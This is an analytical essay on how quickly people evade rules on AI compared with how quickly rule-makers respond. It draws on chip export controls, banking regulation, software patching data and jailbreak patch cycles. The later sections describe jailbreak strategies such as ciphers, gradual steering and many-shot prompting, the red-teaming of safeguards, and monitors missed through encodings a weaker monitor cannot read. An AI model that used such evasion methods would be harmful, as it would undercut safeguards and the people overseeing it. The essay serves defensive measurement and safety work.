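# Speed gaps between evasion and response in AI governance

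## Evasion, response and the gap between them

People and companies often get round rules on artificial intelligence (AI) faster than rule-makers can close the loopholes. On October 7, 2022, the US government barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. By early November, the chip designer Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version whose chip-to-chip connections were slow enough to fall just outside the rule. The government did not announce a rule covering the A800 until October 17, 2023.

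A rule-maker is anyone who sets and enforces a limit, including a company that provides an AI model. In this case it was the US government. Evasion, in the broad sense used here, means getting what a rule-maker meant to prevent, whether by breaking the rule or by staying within its letter, as Nvidia openly did with its sales. Evasion time runs from the day a rule or fix takes effect to the first working use of a workaround, and here it was a month or less. Response time runs from that first use until the workaround stops working, here about eleven months. The speed gap is the difference between the two, roughly ten months. Exposure is what gets through in the meantime, and it depends on how heavily people use the workaround as well as on how long it lasts.

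### Models, chips and those who set the rules

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some companies keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can copy, run and change. A changed copy that someone else maintains and distributes is called a fork.

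Companies add safeguards to stop a model from giving harmful help. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for nearly any request.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. They measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Large runs need many specialised chips, which, unlike software, are physical objects that inspectors can visit. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* gives this as the attraction of regulating compute, and names US limits on China's access to advanced chips as the most prominent attempt. Those limits are export controls, which require exporters to hold a licence before sending listed goods, software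 or technology to certain countries, companies or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports need a licence.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change a safeguard for every user at once without outside approval, though it loses that power over any weights it has published. A government can compel people who would never have agreed to its terms, but only through published rules that the people it regulates can challenge in court.

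### Late law, evaded law and unenforced law

Three different troubles look alike from outside, because in each of them something harmful goes on while the authorities appear to do nothing.

One is the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, the law professor most closely associated with the phrase, writes in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that it arises when a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. The European Union's AI Act is an example. As Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat the largest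 models in the last weeks of talks in December 2023. The Act had not yet been adopted, so nobody could have evaded it. Some existing law did apply to ChatGPT, and Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, as Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues note in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (2025).

Evasion requires an existing rule and someone who has studied it. Nvidia designed the A800 to stay below the connection-speed threshold in the October 2022 rule, and the chip would not have existed without that rule. ChatGPT, by contrast, would have appeared whatever the Commission had drafted in 2021.

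Another case is non-enforcement, where a rule exists but the rule-maker declines to apply it. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The rule, left by the previous administration, set worldwide licence requirements for AI chips. No exporter had to find a workaround. This differs from the hesitation that Just Security describes, in which most states avoid writing strict AI rules at all for fear of driving innovation elsewhere.

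The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A late law needs to be drafted and an evaded one repaired, but neither faster drafting nor better detection helps when a rule's owner has decided to leave it alone. The categories also blur over time. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane 2013) describes a US service that splits a large deposit among many banks so that each piece stays under the federal insurance limit, which allows one depositor to insure as much as $50 million. More than 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane argues that heavy use creates something like a squatter's right, because authorities dislike undoing an innovation that many people have come to rely on. In this case, a slow response had become a decision not to respond. Measurements of a rule-maker's response time should therefore account for whether it was trying to respond.

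### Collingridge, Kane and Marchant

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. His example was the car, whose design engineers could easily have altered in 1908, when no one could have foreseen the air pollution. According to Just Security, Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible than in trying harder to predict harms, so that a late discovery would still be of some use.

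Nobody in this account is trying to evade the rules, but Edward Kane, an economist who studied banking, described firms that do. His *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977) argues against government programmes that steer credit to favoured borrowers. In his account, a control imposes costs on firms, which respond by finding loopholes or disobeying. The control's frustrated sponsors then press officials for new remedies, and the firms adapt again. He wrote that controls and markets "chase each other round and round". Kane called this the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel: regulation is the thesis, avoidance the antithesis, and re-regulation a synthesis that becomes the thesis of the next round.

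Kane is often cited for the idea that regulated firms adapt faster than their regulators. In the 1977 article, he argues that the longer a control stays in force, the more and better ways round it people discover and the further word of them spreads, so unintended effects grow relative to intended ones. He explicitly compares the two sides in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981). There he hypothesises that managers of banks and other deposit institutions adapt more efficiently, on average, than managers of the agencies that oversee them. When technology and markets change faster and less predictably, the firms' responses then come sooner and the regulators' come later. Kane uses this hypothesis to explain US banking in the 1960s and 1970s. It gives a reason to expect a speed gap but doesn't include an estimate of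 its length.

Kane explains his reasons more fully in later work. Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, calls bureaucrats "inherently slower" to react to new kinds of risk than private insurers would be, because agency heads are political appointees with short horizons and political constraints override the agency's economic interest. This comparison covers only public insurers of bank deposits and hypothetical private ones. Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the "Generic" Financial-Services Firm*, adds that firms with their own money at stake learn about new risks earlier and more accurately than officials do. Badly run firms also face the threat of takeover, whereas officials feel comparable pressure mainly in crises and around elections. In his account, the fast firms are those expanding into new markets,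 and they outpace their traditional competitors as well as the regulators.

Kane used stronger wording by the time of the Basel accords, the global banking rules. In his slides *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, Kane (2011) writes that regulation "immediately begets" avoidance, while re-regulation follows "after a long delay", often under pressure from a crisis.

In 2011, Marchant emphasized the speed of the technology itself. Emborg's article quotes his image of "successive waves of technical change" washing over societies, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, the same idea restated. But the two problems seem distinct, because a slow technology would still pose Collingridge's dilemma if its harms stayed hidden until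 everyone depended on it, while a fast one with obvious harms would pose only Marchant's problem.

Marchant's preferred answer is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court directly enforces. In 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology, although he recalls people insisting, some fifteen years before he wrote, that only binding law could govern it. But when he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Soft law can address the lateness of binding law, but it does much less against evasion, because a company that dislikes an unenforced guideline can ignore it without needing a workaround.

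### Why evaders are quick

An evader needs only one route that works, while the rule-maker has to find and close every route worth using, including those nobody has tried yet. Someone attempting a jailbreak can fail repeatedly with little consequence and keep the one attempt that succeeds. Evaders also don't need consent from the people their conduct affects, and they give no notice. The change needed to evade a rule is often small. Kane wrote in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* that US financial firms in the 1980s could legally do most of what the rules prohibited after minor changes to their corporate form and product labels.

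Speed is not a fixed trait of evaders, though. It depends on what the way round costs, and Kane's 1984 paper gives a simple condition for that. Suppose a rule forbids a firm to produce two services together. Let *J* be the cost of producing them jointly, *S* the cost of producing them separately, and *A* the cost of the cheapest known way round the rule. Evasion pays when

*J* + *A* < *S*.

In Kane's example, *J* is 8, *A* is 3 and *S* is 10. Evading costs *J* + *A*, or 11, which is more than *S*, so firms obey. New technology then cuts *J* to 7 and *A* to 2. Evading now costs 9, which is less than *S*, so the rule fails even though its wording hasn't changed.

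A rule-maker that cannot speed up its own response may still be able to raise *A*, the cost of evasion. That cost also varies from place to place. Kane's 2011 slides suggest that the financial crisis hit rich countries hardest partly because banks there could get round capital rules cheaply. Evasion then became cheaper elsewhere, as derivatives trading became cheaper and the loopholes became better defined.

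### What slows the rule-maker

Before responding, a rule-maker must learn that an evasion route exists and establish that it does harm. Currie and colleagues find regulators poorly equipped to do either with AI: many lack the expertise to audit the systems, and rules tend to appear only after significant harm. The risk also changes with how a system is used. A customer-service chatbot poses little danger until someone starts relying on it for mental health advice. Officials may also wait on purpose. Kane observes that they are reluctant to close a loophole until they have had time to understand its effects.

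Procedure takes even longer. In the early 1980s, US law subjected a bank's owner to Federal Reserve supervision only if the bank both took demand deposits and made commercial loans. A company could buy a bank, drop one of the two activities and escape supervision. Kane (1984) reports that the Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker, repeatedly asked Congress during 1983 for a moratorium on such purchases, but other federal regulators did not support him and Congress did not act. On December 14 the Federal Reserve Board widened its own definitions of "demand deposits" and "commercial loans". It gave owners two years to sell or register if they would not further narrow their banks' business. The Supreme Court struck down the new definitions in 1986, and Congress did not change the statute until 1987.

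Part of a long response time is spent obtaining consent. Other agencies had a say in that case, and consultation is slowest where their aims conflict. In Kane's model, agencies re-regulate more slowly and less effectively when an innovation serves one of their goals and damages another. Legislatures have the same trouble on a larger scale. The AI Act's drafters considered letting the Commission revise the list of high-risk uses without repeating the full legislative process. Emborg favours this for its speed but concedes that it gives up some democratic legitimacy, even with Parliament and the Council keeping a right to object.

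A rule-maker's mistakes also do more harm than an evader's, which mostly waste the evader's effort. A mistaken rule binds everyone, including people who were doing nothing harmful. Nearly every form of the risky finance that Kane attacks brought customers some real benefit, and closing the loophole would have taken that away too. Companies face a smaller version of this problem when a tightened safeguard blocks legitimate requests from doctors or security researchers.

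Kane compares regulators with parents, who can punish a child for a clever workaround as if the child had disobeyed. Regulators in a democracy generally cannot, because those they regulate can appeal, lobby and vote. A company providing a model is closer to the parent. Its terms of service may allow it to close an account over conduct no rule described, and it answers to customers and investors every day instead of at elections. Kane's explanation for slow officials therefore fits BIS much better than it fits an AI company patching a model on its own servers.

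## How to time an evasion and the response to it

Timing an evasion starts with writing down the outcome the rule exists to prevent, without naming any particular route to it. For example, the outcome might be Chinese companies obtaining chips good enough to train large models, and Nvidia selling the A800 is one route to it. Someone who times only the A800 will record a success on the day sales stop, whatever customers buy next. The next steps are to date the events on each side, estimate how heavily people use the route, and find out how often new routes appear. The last step is to compare the time the rule-maker needs to respond with the time an evader needs to do the harm.

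### The timing sheet

The dates go on a timing sheet, which splits evasion time into two stages and response time into five. Spread has its own row because it happens at the same time as the response and determines how much gets through.

| Side | Stage | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evader | Discovery | The rule or fix takes effect | Someone finds a way round it |
| Evader | First use | Someone finds a way round it | Someone makes it work |
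| Evader | Spread | Someone makes it work | Use stops growing |
| Rule-maker | Noticing | Someone makes it work | The rule-maker learns of it |
| Rule-maker | Diagnosing | The rule-maker learns of it | The rule-maker understands how it works and what harm it does |
| Rule-maker | Deciding | The rule-maker understands it | The rule-maker settles on a fix |
| Rule-maker | Bringing into force | The rule-maker settles on a fix | The fix takes effect |
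| Rule-maker | Enforcing | The fix takes effect | The way round no longer works |

Some stages take no time, such as when evaders prepare a route while a rule is still a draft, or a tester reports a weakness before anyone abuses it. A stage that nobody can date should stay blank, since a zero would make that side look faster than it was.

Each date also needs a note of its source and precision. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) do this for attacks on software in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. When their records date an attack and a patch to the same day, they list the gap as anywhere from minus one to plus one day and treat the order as unknown.

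Delays at different stages call for different remedies. In the American bank loophole of the 1980s, the Federal Reserve had noticed and diagnosed the problem about four years before Congress changed the statute. Better monitoring would have saved almost none of that time, because it was spent deciding what to do and trying a fix that failed in court.

The sheet should also say who first used the evasion. When a company pays testers to attack its own safeguards, their result shows how quickly a capable person can evade those safeguards, but the test causes no harm. An outsider may first use the evasion later, or may have used it earlier without anyone noticing.

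### Exposure

Exposure is the rate of use multiplied by the response time. If people use a jailbreak 200 times a day and the company patches it after 10 days, 2,000 uses get through. Halving either number halves the total, so a company that cannot patch any faster can still reduce exposure by slowing the jailbreak's spread.

The rate of use seldom stays constant, so exposure usually has to be calculated by adding up the uses day by day. Suppose a hole (an evasion that still works) gets 10 uses a day for 90 days and 1,000 a day for the next 10. Total exposure is 10,900 uses, and the last 10 days account for 92% of it, although they are only a tenth of the response time.

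Software attacks can follow roughly this pattern. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that have not been publicly disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Attacks on 15 of these flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold, probably because other criminals reused attacks that had already worked. A rule-maker that publicises a loophole before it can close it may therefore lead more people to exploit it.

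Counting uses also weights them equally, though some are more harmful than others. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at industrial control systems, exploited one of the 18 flaws. A few uses against such targets may matter more than thousands elsewhere, so a rule-maker that can estimate the harm per use should also multiply by that estimate.

### When new holes keep appearing

A company that runs a model has to deal with a stream of jailbreaks, so it needs to know how many are likely to be open at once. A result from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average:

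*L* = *λW*

Little's law is *L* = *λW*, where *L* is the average number of holes open at any moment, *λ* is the average rate at which new ones appear, and *W* is the average time each stays open. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a three-line proof. If *N* holes appear and close during *T* days, and the days each was open add up to *A*, then the average number open is *A*/*T*, the arrival rate is *N*/*T*, and the average time open is *A*/*N*. Multiplying the last two gives the first. The law works because each day that a hole stays open counts once towards the number open that day and once towards that hole's own duration.

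Little's law holds regardless of the order in which the rule-maker closes loopholes, even when new ones appear in bursts. But it describes a period that has already happened. As Little puts it, "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". Using the law to predict assumes that the rates will last.

An evader usually needs only one hole, so the chance that at least one is open may matter more than the average number. If holes appear at random and independently, at a steady rate, and none has to wait for another to be closed, that chance is

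1 − *e*^(−*λW*).

Suppose a company faces a new jailbreak every 10 days on average, so that *λ* is 0.1 a day. If it closes each one in 1 day, *L* is 0.1 and there is a 9.5% chance that at least one is open at a given moment. If it takes 30 days, *L* is 3 and the chance is 95%. Cutting the response from 30 days to 10 reduces the average number of open jailbreaks by two-thirds but lowers the chance only to 63%, so an evader who looks on a random day will still usually find one.

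Real holes often violate the independence assumption. One new technique may open several at once, and for the same *L*, this clustering leaves more days with no holes open. Limited staff have the opposite effect, because when many holes open together, each takes longer to close and *W* rises.

Growth in *λ* can outweigh a faster response. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to use. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports on more than a billion records of organisations fixing these flaws, collected by the security company Qualys. Over four years, the number of instances to fix rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw rose from 31 million to 184 million. By those figures, the share still open fell from about 45% to 35%, so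 organisations had become quicker by this measure but had about six times as many unfixed instances. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. Qualys sells security software and has an interest in that conclusion, but the backlog calculation doesn't depend on it.

The law also lets us calculate any one of its three quantities from the other two. In *The Known Unknowns*, Frei (2013) estimated that half a dozen companies could together sell more than 100 software exploits a year, leaving 85 in private hands on any given day. Dividing 85 by 100 a year gives an average private life of about 310 days. This is so close to Bilge and Dumitras's 312 days that Frei may well have started from their figure. If so, the match doesn't independently confirm it.

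*W* has to be a mean, but people who study patching usually report medians. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) gives a mean window of 34.2 days for one collection of flaws, with a median of 9 days and a range of 1 to 834 days. If a new hole appears every 10 days, using the median would give an *L* of 0.9 and a 59% chance of an open hole, while using the mean gives 3.4 and 97%. A few holes that stay open for years barely change the median, but they add a lot to the number open today.

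### How long the harm takes

A response helps only if it takes less time than the evader needs. Someone who wants to copy a model's weights may need access only once, for a few hours. But training a large model on rented chips can take months, so a rule-maker that cuts off access after a week will stop most of that work.

Attacks on computer networks vary just as widely in speed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which may then run ransomware. The median time to that hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The median time before an intrusion was detected was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. A defender who responds a day after the break-in is therefore too late to prevent the typical hand-off but early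 enough to cut short most espionage. However, the time to detection doesn't show when spies got what they wanted, and some may have done so in the first week.

The comparison changes when an evader can move from one hole to the next. In the example with 30-day repairs, the wait between the last hole closing and a new one opening averages 10 days, and these waits make up only 5% of the time, so an unbroken run with at least one hole open lasts about 191 days on average. An evader who learns of every hole as it appears could finish a four-month task, although the average hole lasts only one month. With 1-day repairs, the average run is barely longer than a day. Some developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, assume a reaction time. For persistent evaders, that assumption should be tested against the length of these runs.

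### Delays in software patching

Few people have tried to measure regulatory delay, and those who have mostly timed how long a law took to appear after a new technology. That delay, known as the pacing problem, is a poor guide to how long a loophole stays open once the law exists. Software security has much more data on how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly defenders fix them.

*The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) measures how long developers take to create a patch after someone reports a flaw. The telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, covered in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), measures how long organisations take to finish applying patches. The results look inconsistent because the two measurements start and stop at different points.

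| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | First sign of an attack | Public disclosure | Mean 312 days |
| Frei | A buyer privately acquires the flaw | Patch available | Mean 151 days |
| *The Secret Life of CVEs* | Someone reports the flaw | Patch created | Median 34 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | First recorded exploitation | First recorded patch | Median 7.6 days, where the patch came second |
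| Abbasi | Organisation detects the flaw | That instance closed | Median 9 days |
| Help Net Security | Organisation detects the flaw | Flaw fully patched | Median 43 days |

The last two rows describe work in the same year but differ almost fivefold, probably because Abbasi counts each affected instance separately, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has dealt with all of them. Verizon's median was 32 days a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%.

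Mandiant measures attackers' speed by the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives averages of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025. A negative average means that exploitation typically starts before a patch exists. However, the series combines zero-days, which are exploited before a patch exists, with flaws first exploited after a patch is released. In 2023, 70% of the 138 exploited flaws were zero-days. A rising share of zero-days, or better detection of them, would lower the average even if attackers had become no faster at exploiting flaws that already had patches. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy separate the two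 groups for this reason.

An AI company repairing a safeguard on its own servers does much the same work as a software developer writing a patch, but its customers don't have to install anything. The 34-day figure is therefore a closer comparison than the 43-day one. Open weights are more like installed software, because anyone with an old copy can keep running it. Patching data are little help in estimating how long a government needs to get other people's agreement, which Kane's banking cases suggest is the slowest stage.

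### How measurement misleads

The most obvious gap in the data is the evasions that nobody noticed. Of the 18 flaws in Bilge and Dumitras's study, 11 had never appeared in earlier accounts of zero-day attacks, and their own method missed about eight known cases a year. Missing cases make estimates of *λ* and exposure too low. They probably also make response times look too short, since holes that escape notice for years are absent from the data.

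An average closure time that counts only closed holes has the same bias. Survival analysis avoids it by tracking the share of holes still open at each age. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Abbasi's survival curve for 2025 flattens at about 9%, or some 47 million instances with no near-term prospect of closure, which an average over closed cases would leave out.

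Looking only at successful evasions can also make evaders seem faster than they are. Mandiant's series covers only flaws that someone exploited, and a study of famous loopholes covers only rules that someone got around. Rules that held have no evasion time, so the average leaves them out. A rule-maker estimating how fast its next rule will fail should include rules that haven't failed yet.

Dating first use from the first public report shifts the speed gap by twice the reporting delay, because it makes the evasion look slower and the response look faster by the same number of days. Suppose a rule takes effect on day 0, someone gets round it on day 20, a newspaper reports this on day 50, and the rule-maker closes the loophole on day 80. The evasion took 20 days and the response took 60, a gap of 40 days. An analyst who dated first use from the newspaper report would put the evasion at 50 days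 and the response at 30, and wrongly conclude that the rule-maker was faster by 20 days.

Even in a field that keeps careful records, recorded dates are normally later than the events. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date exploitation for 3,756 flaws, but for 2,401 of them the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. For 875, the date came from sensors that had detected an attack directly. The evidence may also have disappeared by the time anyone looks. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep activity logs for 90.

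The opposite mistake is to record the publication of a method as its first use. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement took 40% of its exploitation dates from a data feed that did this. After they corrected the error, the median delay before a patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. The same mistake is easy to make with published jailbreaks, since a paper that describes one proves that it works but not that anyone has misused it.

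The response is also hard to date, because a published rule may not yet be in force. The eleven months counted earlier for the A800 end at the government's announcement, so they leave out any time before the new rule bound Nvidia. A government can also suspend a rule after publishing it, as the United States has done with chip rules, and the delay then resumes. Stopping the count at publication therefore makes the response time look too short. Patch records can overstate it, because the first dated fix is often one that a distributor packaged well after the original developer released it. Only 15.7% of the flaws in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data had a dated patch. They warn that the interval between exploitation and patch dates is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true interval, because both dates can be late.

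Closing one route may also just shift evasion to another. Kutscher reports that as automated filters improved, email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11%. A timing sheet for email alone would show the rule-maker winning. Measuring the outcome across every route corrects this. The closure may still have been worthwhile, because a phone call takes more effort than a mass email, so attackers who switched may be working harder for each victim.

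## Jailbreaks, banned accounts and the time it takes to patch

Even a company that runs a model on its own servers needs several steps to close a jailbreak. Staff first have to find out that one has worked. A classifier may flag the answer as the model produces it, a reviewer may find it later in the logs, or an outside tester may report the jailbreak. Staff then reproduce the attack and generalise from it, for example by generating many variants, so that the fix blocks more than one wording. They use the variants to retrain a classifier or the model, or they adjust a filter. Before deploying the change, they check how many harmless requests the system now refuses, and after deployment they attack it again.

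### Which steps take hours and which take weeks

Repairs to the software around a model can take a day. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that, combined with an attack on the AI itself, let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed them within one business day. The security company Aurascape reported another flaw in the agent on August 4, 2025. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. Both repair times are measured from the report, so they leave out any time when someone else was already using the flaw.

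Changes to safeguards tend to take longer. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week and worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some problems needed only engineering changes, while others needed further classifier training. In 2026, four private organisations tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI had dealt with all their findings by launch, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

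Making the model itself refuse more reliably can mean waiting for the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, eight weeks after it published the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new training techniques with making Astra harder to jailbreak. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the earlier family.

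A company with a stored set of harmless requests can quickly check for false refusals, but customers will make requests that no stored set contains. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones did. It acknowledges that they also hinder some legitimate users, who can retry on a less capable model. So a company in a hurry can deploy an overly broad fix and narrow it later, but some customers will have legitimate requests refused in the meantime.

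After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI released several updates. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version then prevented the institute from verifying how well the final setup held up. The jailbreak therefore has no confirmed patch date.

### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed making the patch cycle the main defence against jailbreaks. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best new defences within hours of their release. The paper suggested that companies could watch for successful jailbreaks and use a few examples to block the whole class, instead of trying to resist every attack in advance.

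They tested this in a simulation with six attack strategies. One gradually steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic, another hides the request in a cipher, and a third fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each had a guard, a classifier that checks requests before they reach the model. For each strategy, another language model imitated the observed jailbreaks to produce 1,000 attempts covering a range of harmful requests, a step the researchers call proliferation.

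Five defences then used the imitations. One generated text patterns to filter out similar prompts, and another retrained the guard. A third trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. A fourth showed the guard the five most similar known attacks, and the fifth added protective text to the user's request.

Retraining the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of unseen variants, such as those using a different cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Text patterns also worked well against the original strategies but lost more of their effect on variants. Generating more imitations made retraining much more effective.

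The retrained guard refused few more harmless requests than the original did. Peng and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect their test, because the retraining included some requests from the collection they tested on, while the original guard had probably never trained on it.

A jailbreak variant can remain usable even after a patch cuts its success rate 15-fold. If it worked half the time before the patch, it now works 3.3% of the time, and someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 240-fold reduction, the chance would be about 4%. The patch is therefore much more effective against people who copy a known jailbreak than against those who adapt it, unless something limits the number of attempts.

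### Can a company recognise a successful jailbreak?

Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could detect harmful answers after sending them, but not while the model was producing them. They reasoned that customers want to see answers as they appear, checking costs money and human review is slow. In the experiments, they used a separate classifier to label which attacks had succeeded and treated its labels as correct, so the simulated company never missed a jailbreak that counted as successful.

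Companies have since become better at checking answers in time to block harmful ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to block it.

Automated systems still don't recognise harm reliably. On OpenAI's own set of difficult test cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used three automated graders to judge whether jailbreaks had worked. The graders were given the attacker's goal and a checklist of harmful content to look for, but they still missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers judged to be successful jailbreaks.

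A monitor that misses a jailbreak once may miss it every time for the same reason, so repeated use won't necessarily expose it. If the monitor instead had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each use, it would catch at least one of three uses more than 99% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that an attacker and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Such a jailbreak could keep working indefinitely, however quickly the company can retrain its classifiers.

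Companies can respond by finding jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals use them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards, and 0% after further fixes. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

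OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure old vulnerabilities had not returned. This kind of work can fix a vulnerability before anyone misuses it, but it can't help with attacks that the search misses, and the UK institute kept finding such attacks on GPT-5.6.

### Turning evasion effort into risk

How quickly developers need to patch jailbreaks depends on how much harm people can do in the meantime. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate this.

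The developer first hires a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and gives them a representative set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each member gets the model to fulfil for a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards. Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm rises with the time spent on an attempt, and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues define novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

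Let *w*(*t*) be the share of novices who will spend time *t* on an attempt and *p*(*t*) their chance of success. If *N* of them try in a year, the expected number of successes is

*N* × Σ *w*(*t*) *p*(*t*).

Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) because people spend part of the time evading them. The developer estimates the risk in a world without its assistant and in one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

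Suppose 100 novices try each year, and each gives up after three months without success. Without the assistant, one succeeds. With an unguarded assistant, five would succeed, but evading the safeguards takes so long that only two do. The assistant therefore adds one success a year instead of four.

The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly identified jailbreaks, including those that outsiders report for a reward. Yet Clymer and colleagues allow a month to bring risk back down, a figure they call an arbitrary placeholder. Daily retraining is only the last part of a response, after the developer has an example of the jailbreak. The month also has to cover harder cases, in which the developer might redesign a safeguard or restrict access to the model.

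To justify waiting a month, the developer must show that risk would stay below its threshold for at least that long even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. It also keeps a red team working after launch, following black markets and social media, so it can see evasion getting easier before the risk crosses the threshold.

Slow detection undermines this argument. If a jailbreak goes unnoticed for 60 days and the developer then patches it in one day, it stays open for 61 days. Halving the patching time would save half a day. If new jailbreaks arrived every 10 days, as in the earlier example for Little's law, about six would be open at a time, compared with an average of 0.1 if detection were immediate. The one-month forecast would no longer cover the period when people could misuse the model, and a two-month forecast might exceed the threshold.

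Clymer and colleagues are not entirely consistent about when the month begins. Their main claim starts it when the developer identifies rising risk, but a footnote includes the time needed to notice it. A real developer should use the footnote's version, because under the main claim the month never begins if nobody notices a jailbreak.

The effect of a quick patch also depends on how long the harmful task takes. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that take more than two weeks. Patching a jailbreak within a day may interrupt such an attempt, unless the novice can collect all the necessary answers at once.

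### How long jailbreaks take to find

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, although some now take its experts much longer to break. It compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024–25, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first model, but the second took more than 7 hours and required a new one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

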